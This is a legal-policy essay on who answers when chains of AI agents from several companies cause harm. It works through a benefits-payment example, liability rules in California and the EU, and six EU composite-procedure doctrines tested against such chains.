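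California, through its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, comparing the company's conduct to a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights. The state wants the court to make the company change its practices and pay financial penalties, according to *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (Farrell, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state had singled the company out for problems that other developers share, which may be true but is a weak defence.

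The European Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, though officially it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc explains that the legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter say the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far.

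The Product Liability Directive would not fill this gap. It compensates only natural persons, so a company has no claim under it when an agent enters the company's systems. It also does not make a manufacturer liable for a product that the manufacturer has neither placed on the market nor put into service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, said in an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament see the incidents as evidence of such gaps.

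In October, Socialist and Green MEPs called for new liability rules, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison makes her case look weaker than it is, because the new directive already treats defective software like a defective charger. She also wants a new law to cover testing and development, which would address a real gap. Stanciuc reports that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

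### Chains that cross several developers

Anita Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that all these rules assume one AI system with an identifiable developer. In the chains she has in mind, company X's agent hands part of a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, and no human chose the combination. If harm comes from the way the three interact, she sees a problem with each of the usual legal doctrines:

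- Product liability treats components as fixed parts that an assembler selected. Here the first agent selected them while running, so it is unclear whether its developer assembled anything.
- An employer or other principal answers for acts it authorised. When agents delegate to each other across companies, the authorisation is hard to trace, and the deployer may not know which agents worked for it.
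- Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but they need to know what each contributed, and most chains don't record that.

She adds that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies cannot blame the AI, but this seems the weakest part of her case. The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused the harm, so on a natural reading none of the three can blame the AI. The law leaves open how much each should pay.

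Her first point is stronger, though the EU has dealt with part of it. Under its directive, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The company is also liable for harm caused by components whose connection it authorised. If a vendor gave its orchestrator a list of approved tools, it has arguably authorised every tool on the list. If it let the orchestrator search the internet for tools, it could say it had only made the connection possible. A vendor that exercised less control would then be liable for less, which is the wrong incentive. Judges could avoid this by treating unrestricted tool selection as a defect in the orchestrator itself.

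Srinivasan recommends that regulators require a log at every handoff and a verifiable identity that ties each agent to its developer. She also wants legislators to choose a rule for dividing liability, and suggests three: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption is attractive because it gives the victim a defendant at once and puts the burden of proof on the company most likely to have the records. But it would be a poor fit if the city wrote its own simple orchestrator to connect three expensive commercial agents, because the burden would then fall on the party that knew least about how those agents worked.

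### Who should pay

A victim can find the deployer. The family knows that the city stopped its benefit, but it may never learn who built the assessment agent. The city also chose to use the chain, saved money by doing so, and set the limits on the payment agent. Making the city pay gives it a reason to choose its vendors carefully. But a deployer often cannot inspect what it buys, so it may pay for a flaw it could not see without learning how to avoid the next one.

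Making the developer pay puts the cost on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. One vendor can add a birth-date check for every city that uses its agents, so each city doesn't have to discover the need for one on its own. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. But those developers are the hardest to hold liable fairly. A company that trains a general model does not know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to stop housing benefits, and it does not control how much time a caseworker gets to read a file. The case for making the vendor pay is much stronger, because the vendor designed its agents for this task.

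If everyone at fault is jointly liable, the family doesn't have to settle any of this before it gets paid. Critics usually object that victims will pursue the richest defendant, however small its part. A lookup company that was 5% at fault could end up paying for everything. It might then refuse requests from agents it can't identify, which would make chains less flexible but probably safer.

Dividing liability by fault avoids that unfairness and gives each party a reason to take care in proportion to its own failings, but it also requires the most evidence. Tools for finding the faulty step still often identify the wrong one. The families least able to pay for experts would have to prove each company's percentage of fault, and they would lose any share they could not prove or collect.

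The best arrangement has two stages, as in *Kočner*. The victim can recover full compensation from any party at fault, and the parties then settle their shares among themselves. Article 82 of the GDPR and the Product Liability Directive both work this way for the harms they cover.

Contracts can greatly reduce what one party at fault recovers from another after compensating the victims. A vendor's terms often cap what it owes its customer, for example at one year's fees. Suppose 200 families each lose 10,000 euros, and a court would hold the vendor 60% at fault and its customer, a city, 40%. If the city pays the families the full 2 million euros, it should recover 1.2 million from the vendor. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at 150,000 euros, the city bears 1.85 million, or 92.5% of the loss, despite being 40% at fault.

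The cap leaves the vendor with little reason to add the check, though it does not reduce what the families receive from the city. Companies can also push losses onto consumers. *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French AI news outlet ActuIA, reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer. The article adds that the new directive will make companies that sell agents under their own brand pay for harm to people, but not for lost money.

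Vendors have a reasonable case for caps on their liability. A small company that earns 150,000 euros a year from a city could not insure itself against unlimited claims, and without a cap it might not sell to cities. The European Union's directive allows for this by letting a manufacturer that uses a small software maker's component agree not to seek recourse from that maker. The argument is weaker for a large vendor, and weaker still if the buyer could not have detected the flaw. A city could accept a cap for ordinary errors but insist on a much higher one for failures to check whose data the agents are using.

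## Which EU rules carry over to chains of AI agents

Liability law helps decide who pays the family in the benefits example, but not which step the family can challenge or what each party should have checked before passing work on. EU courts have dealt with both questions in composite procedures, and six of their rules look useful for chains of AI agents. But the courts developed those rules for public authorities, and some fit agents much better than others.

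### Automation inside composite procedures

Herwig Hofmann, a professor of public law at the University of Luxembourg, uses the term "cyber delegation" for giving software part of an authority's power to decide. Hofmann (2021) argued in a working paper that legal safeguards must take account of which phases of a decision involve software. In a chapter of *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (Hofmann and Pflücke, 2024), he compares cyber delegation with delegation to an outside body under the *Meroni* judgment, which requires an authority to supervise how that body uses the delegated powers. For software, he concludes that the law must fix the main criteria in advance and that someone must keep checking the results.

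The Court of Justice took a similar position in a 2022 case on air passenger data. It held that where legislation requires predetermined criteria, authorities may not use self-learning systems that change those criteria without human intervention or review. Hofmann thinks this statement may not have been essential to the judgment, and reads it as excluding systems that nobody can review, not machine learning as such.

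The legal scholar Simona Demková calls most of these decisions "semi-automated". For example, an official handling a residence permit searches the Schengen Information System and gets a hit on another country's alert. The official formally decides, but the hit indicates what to do. *The decisional value of information in European semi-automated decision-making* (Demková, 2021) argues that such information has turned from an aid into a "key decisional asset". A shorter piece, *The Decisional Value of Information in (Semi-)automated Decision-making*, compares the hit with expert advice, which officials also tend to follow. The law requires experts to have qualifications, take care and give reasons, but has no similar safeguards for the hit. Her book *Automated Decision-Making and Effective Remedies* calls for a deep review of the procedure behind such decisions.

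In *Evolving AI-based automation*, Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue that an official who is merely "pushing the final button" would have to search the databases by hand to form an independent view, and would rarely have the time. They suspect that some of what others call automation bias is actually pressure created by the procedure. They still think existing principles of good administration are adequate if the law describes the system beforehand and each decision comes with detailed reasons, especially about the data.

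The most detailed proposals come from ReNEUAL, a network of researchers on EU administrative law. It drafted a model code of administrative procedure between 2009 and 2014 and finished revising it for automated procedures in 2026. The code is a scholarly proposal, not law. In *Digital Administration*, Hofmann, Mir and Schneider examined how the older version would apply to automation. One article of that version requires an authority to assess independently any information it receives through a shared system. Another requires the authority to investigate each case carefully, and Hofmann, Mir and Schneider hold that it keeps this duty even if a contractor designed the software.

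In Verfassungsblog's *Rethinking the Notion of the File* (2025), Hofmann compares composite procedures with decisions that pass between software and people. Csatlós regards the databases as part of the procedure because they shape the information authorities act on. In *New Regulatory Approaches under the EU's Legislation on Digitalisation*, Hofmann (2025) adds that composite structures increasingly include private companies, and that the position of individuals in them is often unclear. But all of this work concerns automation in regulation and public administration. The six tests below apply the courts' rules to chains of agents from several companies, which is an inference that goes beyond what these scholars argue.

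### Responsibility follows real discretion

When one authority drafts a decision and another adopts it, each can blame the other. The EU courts assign responsibility to the authority that had the legal power to decide otherwise. The ECB therefore had to answer for its decision on Berlusconi's shares, although the Bank of Italy had proposed it. The city in the benefits example could have rejected the agents' calculation, so under this rule it must answer for the notice.

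The rule works for the city as an organisation. It does not work for the caseworker, who had the power to refuse but may not have had a fair chance to notice the error. Legal power should therefore determine only which organisation is responsible. In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice also looked beyond formal power.

The rule can also excuse the wrong party. If the city cannot change how the vendor's agent matches records, the vendor resembles the region of Liguria in *Borelli*, whose negative opinion left the Commission no choice. But an Italian court could review that opinion, whereas no court annuls a vendor's product design. It also counts against the city that it chose its vendor and could have insisted on a birth-date check, while EU legislation made the Commission depend on Liguria's opinion. A deployer should not be able to avoid responsibility by buying a system that leaves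 it no discretion.

### A single forum for the whole chain

The *Berlusconi* ruling sent the whole procedure to the EU courts so that two sets of judges would not contradict each other. The family faces a similar risk, because the court hearing its challenge to the notice might find that comparing birth dates was the vendor's job, while the court hearing its claim against the vendor might find that it was the city's. A single forum with power over both the city and the vendor would have to decide whose job it was.

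There is usually no such forum for a chain that several companies supply. The EU courts get their jurisdiction from Treaties that every member state accepted, but the city's contract with the vendor may send disputes to arbitration, and the lookup company may be in another country. Even within the EU, exclusive jurisdiction means that no court can enforce national law against some breaches. A special tribunal for AI would create the same kind of gap unless it could also apply benefits law, data protection law and contract law.

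A more modest rule would still help. It would let the court that reviews the final act examine every earlier step and order whoever holds the records to produce them. The court's findings would not bind a company that took no part in the case, but the family would at least learn what happened.

### Defects from earlier steps

Under derivative illegality, the family could argue that the notice is unlawful because it is based on a stranger's income. The family would not need to show which agent made the mistake.

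It is harder to establish what counts as a defect in an agent's work than in a national supervisor's draft. The draft can be unlawful because the law regulates how the supervisor prepares it, but hardly any law governs how a retrieval agent phrases a query. Hofmann points out that program code is not an act that the EU courts can annul, or even review indirectly when someone challenges a decision based on it. Review therefore has to start from the individual decision and its documentation. The model code can avoid the need to find a defect in a particular agent's work, because it places the duty to investigate on the authority. If nobody compared the birth dates, the city investigated carelessly, whichever agent should have compared them.

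Some defects leave no trace that a court could find. When the European Food Safety Authority assesses a risk, software screens the titles and abstracts of several thousand scientific papers and keeps a few hundred papers. Human experts write the final opinion, but they never see the papers that the software wrongly excluded, and nothing in the opinion shows that those papers are missing. Hofmann's article on the file proposes requiring a record of the information that a system discarded as well as what it used. Without that record, courts applying derivative illegality would catch false evidence much more often than missing evidence.

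When a private company runs the chain, there may be no public act to annul. If the company's agents refuse someone a flat because of a mix-up, the applicant needs a right to have the refusal reconsidered, and that right may not exist outside data protection and discrimination law.

### Checking that an authorisation exists

In *WS v Frontex*, the Court of Justice required the coordinator of a return flight to check that a return decision existed for every passenger, but not to check whether the decision was correct. In a chain of agents, this duty would fall on whoever runs the orchestrator, since software cannot owe a legal duty. Before the payment agent acts, the system would check for a signed approval naming this family and this notice. A computer can do this in every case using almost no resources, so the rule suits agents even better than it suits border officials.

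The check alone would not have saved the family's flat, because the caseworker had approved the notice and it named the right parent; the mistake was in the evidence. But the Court also refused to let Frontex rely on a list that did not show what Frontex needed to know. By the same reasoning, the city should not rely on an income record until it shows that the income is the parent's. The city can check this by comparing two dates, without recalculating the benefit.

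This extends the judgment from authorisations to evidence, and so comes close to the model code's duty to assess information independently. But that duty concerns information from other authorities. In the older version, the rules on shared information did not cover exchanges between authorities and private parties, such as the city's use of the lookup company.

A chain of AI agents lacks a clear legal basis like the regulation that required a written return decision for every passenger. Legislation or a contract would have to specify which of the agents' actions need authorisation and who must give it.

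### Paying the victim before settling the shares

In *Kočner*, the victim did not have to prove whether Europol or the Slovak authorities had caused the leak. Under the same rule, the family would have to show that someone in the chain used the wrong person's data and that this caused its loss. It could then recover its full loss from the city, which would seek reimbursement from the others. The GDPR and the Product Liability Directive also allow full recovery from one party, but only once the victim has proved that party liable. The *Kočner* rule would largely remove that burden.

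It was clear in *Kočner* who was cooperating, but it may not be in a chain of AI agents. An orchestrator might call a translation tool just once, for a cent. If everyone who handled the case owed the whole amount, the translation company could have to pay for the loss of a flat. The rule should therefore cover only the deployer and the companies that agreed in advance to take part in this kind of decision. Anyone else should pay only if the victim proves they were at fault.

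Europol and Slovakia could also both afford to pay, and Europol's Management Board could divide the cost between them. A chain has no such board, its members can go bankrupt, and their contracts may limit how much one member can recover from another. These are good reasons for a city to negotiate better contracts or require insurance, but not to make the family wait.

### When the defendant holds the records

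In *Hamoudi*, detailed and consistent evidence was enough to oblige the General Court to obtain Frontex's records. The family has even less chance to gather evidence than Hamoudi had, since it never saw the agents at work. It could produce payslips showing a lower income than the one in the notice, and that should be enough for a court to order the city to disclose its file. Hofmann says such a file should contain the information the system used, where it came from and how the system combined it, in a form people can read.

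This reasoning carries over to chains of AI agents almost unchanged, and the Product Liability Directive already applies something similar to defective products. But the vendor and the model developer may hold some of the records, so an order against the city alone might produce little. The court could then count a missing record against the party that had a duty to keep it or to obtain it by contract.

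A company that deals with another company's agents can keep its own logs, so it should expect less help than the family.

### Where agents differ from authorities

Unlike an authority, which is a legal person with a budget, an AI agent has no assets. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions, but the reasons an agent gives may not describe what led to its result. Someone else has to adopt the reasons and answer for them. At the EU's trade mark office, a tool suggests whether two products or services are similar and offers reasons from earlier decisions, but an official decides and the parties can appeal. Hofmann and colleagues see no problem with this. It is a good arrangement as long as the officials sometimes disagree with the tool.

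Legislation also fixes the stages of a composite procedure, so a claimant's lawyer can list them before the procedure begins. An orchestrator that chooses its tools at run time may follow a different route in every case, so the lawyer can list the stages only afterwards, and only if someone recorded them. In the passenger-data ruling, the court objected to systems that change their own criteria. A chain that changes its own stages seems even harder to reconcile with that reasoning, though the case did not concern one. A city can avoid the problem by fixing the route and the permitted tools for every decision that takes something away from someone. Hofmann and colleagues likewise conclude that a simpler system based on fixed conditions will often be preferable to an opaque one that learns.

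The gaps also have different causes. In composite procedures, they come mainly from the division between EU and national courts, and closing some of them would require a new Treaty. In chains of agents, they come from contracts, national borders and records that nobody kept. A city with enough bargaining power can close many of these gaps with a better contract, but even a large buyer may not have that power. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases, awarded a 302 million euro contract for a system that matches faces and fingerprints. The agency tests how well such systems perform, but it cannot check the training data for bias because its contractors treat that data as a business secret.

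Annulment works best when a court can restore what the decision took away. In the benefits example, a court can annul the notice and restore the payments, but it may not be able to return the flat if another tenant is living there.

The last difference is the number of decisions. The EU courts spent years on individual decisions about one bank at a time. In Norway, according to Galetta and Hofmann, software already handles more than 70% of applications to the state's student loan fund. Most people who receive a wrong decision from such a system will never go to court, and a judgment for one of them helps the others only if the authority looks for the same fault in their cases.

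Part of the answer is to review the system as well as individual decisions. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling on the automated analysis of communications data, the Court of Justice required that a court or independent body be able to review the decision to authorise the analysis. It also required regular checks that the criteria and databases were reliable and up to date. A single review of the benefits chain before launch might have found the missing birth-date check for every family.

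Authorities can also reserve human review for decisions that hurt someone. The EU's travel authorisation system, ETIAS, approves an application automatically if its checks find nothing. Otherwise, people verify the result, and a national official decides and gives reasons. De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* discusses a data-mining program that wrongly demands extra tax and a penalty, and cites the argument that procedural guarantees matter most for unfavourable automated decisions. A benefits office could likewise let agents confirm payments but not stop them.

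### Challenging a step before the end

EU courts normally wait for the final act before they review a decision, but agents can act before the chain has finished. Suppose the payment agent suspended the benefit as soon as the assessment agent reported an overpayment, and the caseworker read the notice a month later. A court that waited for the notice would act too late to help the recipient pay that month's rent.

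The test in *IBM* already covers this case, since it depends on whether a measure changes someone's legal position, whatever its form. A suspension does, so the family could challenge it immediately. A harder case is a step that doesn't itself change anyone's legal position but settles the outcome in practice, as the assessment does if caseworkers approve nearly every notice. Demková wants the law to recognise the indirect legal effects of such automated conduct. Davis and Schwemer, in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, would count a recommendation as a "decision" if it leads to a particular outcome for someone.

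Both proposals need a limit. The benefits chain has seven handoffs, so at 100,000 cases a year, opening each handoff to challenge would allow 700,000 disputes, nearly all of them about steps that harmed nobody. It would be more sensible to allow a separate challenge only when a step has effects outside the chain that nobody can fully reverse, or when later steps nearly always adopt its result and whoever makes the final decision cannot explain that result. The suspension would meet the first condition, and the assessment might meet the second. The query to the lookup tool would meet neither, but the family could still complain about it when challenging the notice.

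People can challenge a decision without a lawsuit. In an EU pilot project, software searches satellite images for breaches of the rules on farm subsidies. It only raises alerts, which a person checks on the images or in the field, and the farmer can point out errors before the authority refuses the money. German law requires an authority that uses automated equipment to consider significant facts that a participant raises and that the automated procedure would not have investigated. Under that rule, if a parent wrote "That is not my income", someone would have to look into it. When nobody can reverse a step, a pause and a chance to object are more useful than a right to sue afterwards.

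### Whether strict liability would be enough

Someone might object that most of this is unnecessary. If the deployer had to pay for every harm its chain caused, regardless of fault, the family would not care who had discretion or which agent made the error.

The objection is largely right about compensation. The family would still have to show that the chain caused its loss, but it could collect from the city without identifying which party was at fault. For a financial dispute between two companies, strict liability and a well-drafted contract would probably work better than any rule borrowed from EU procedure.

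But paying for the flat would not cancel the demand for 4,800 euros or restart the benefit. To achieve either, the family has to challenge the notice. Some harm also cannot be compensated. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm assessed families' risk but did not take the decisions. According to *When is a decision automated*, thousands of families fell into debt, and more than a thousand children went into care as a result of the accusations. A duty to verify and a chance to object apply before the harm happens, whereas liability applies afterwards and prevents harm only if the deployer reacts to the cost. Even then, the deployer needs records to find out what to repair, and rules on recourse to recover the money from whoever caused the loss.

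### The six rules compared

Two of the rules carry over largely as they are, three need changes, and one does not carry over.

| Rule | Result | What a chain of agents requires |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility follows real discretion | Carries over with changes | Legal power identifies the organisation that answers, but an individual's blame depends on what that person could notice and stop. A deployer cannot plead that its vendor left it no choice. |
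| One forum reviews the whole chain | Does not carry over | Usually no court has power over every company involved. The court that reviews the final act should still be able to examine the earlier steps. |
| An upstream defect taints the final act | Carries over with changes | An agent's error has to count as a breach of the deployer's own duty to investigate, and the record must include what the system discarded. |
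| A coordinator must verify that an authorisation exists | Carries over | Legislation or a contract must specify which actions need an authorisation. |
| The victim is paid before the parties settle their shares | Carries over with changes | The rule should cover the deployer and the companies that agreed to take part, but not every tool that an agent happened to call. |
| The burden of proof eases when the defendant holds the records | Carries over | Someone must have a duty to keep the records, including those that a vendor or model developer holds. |
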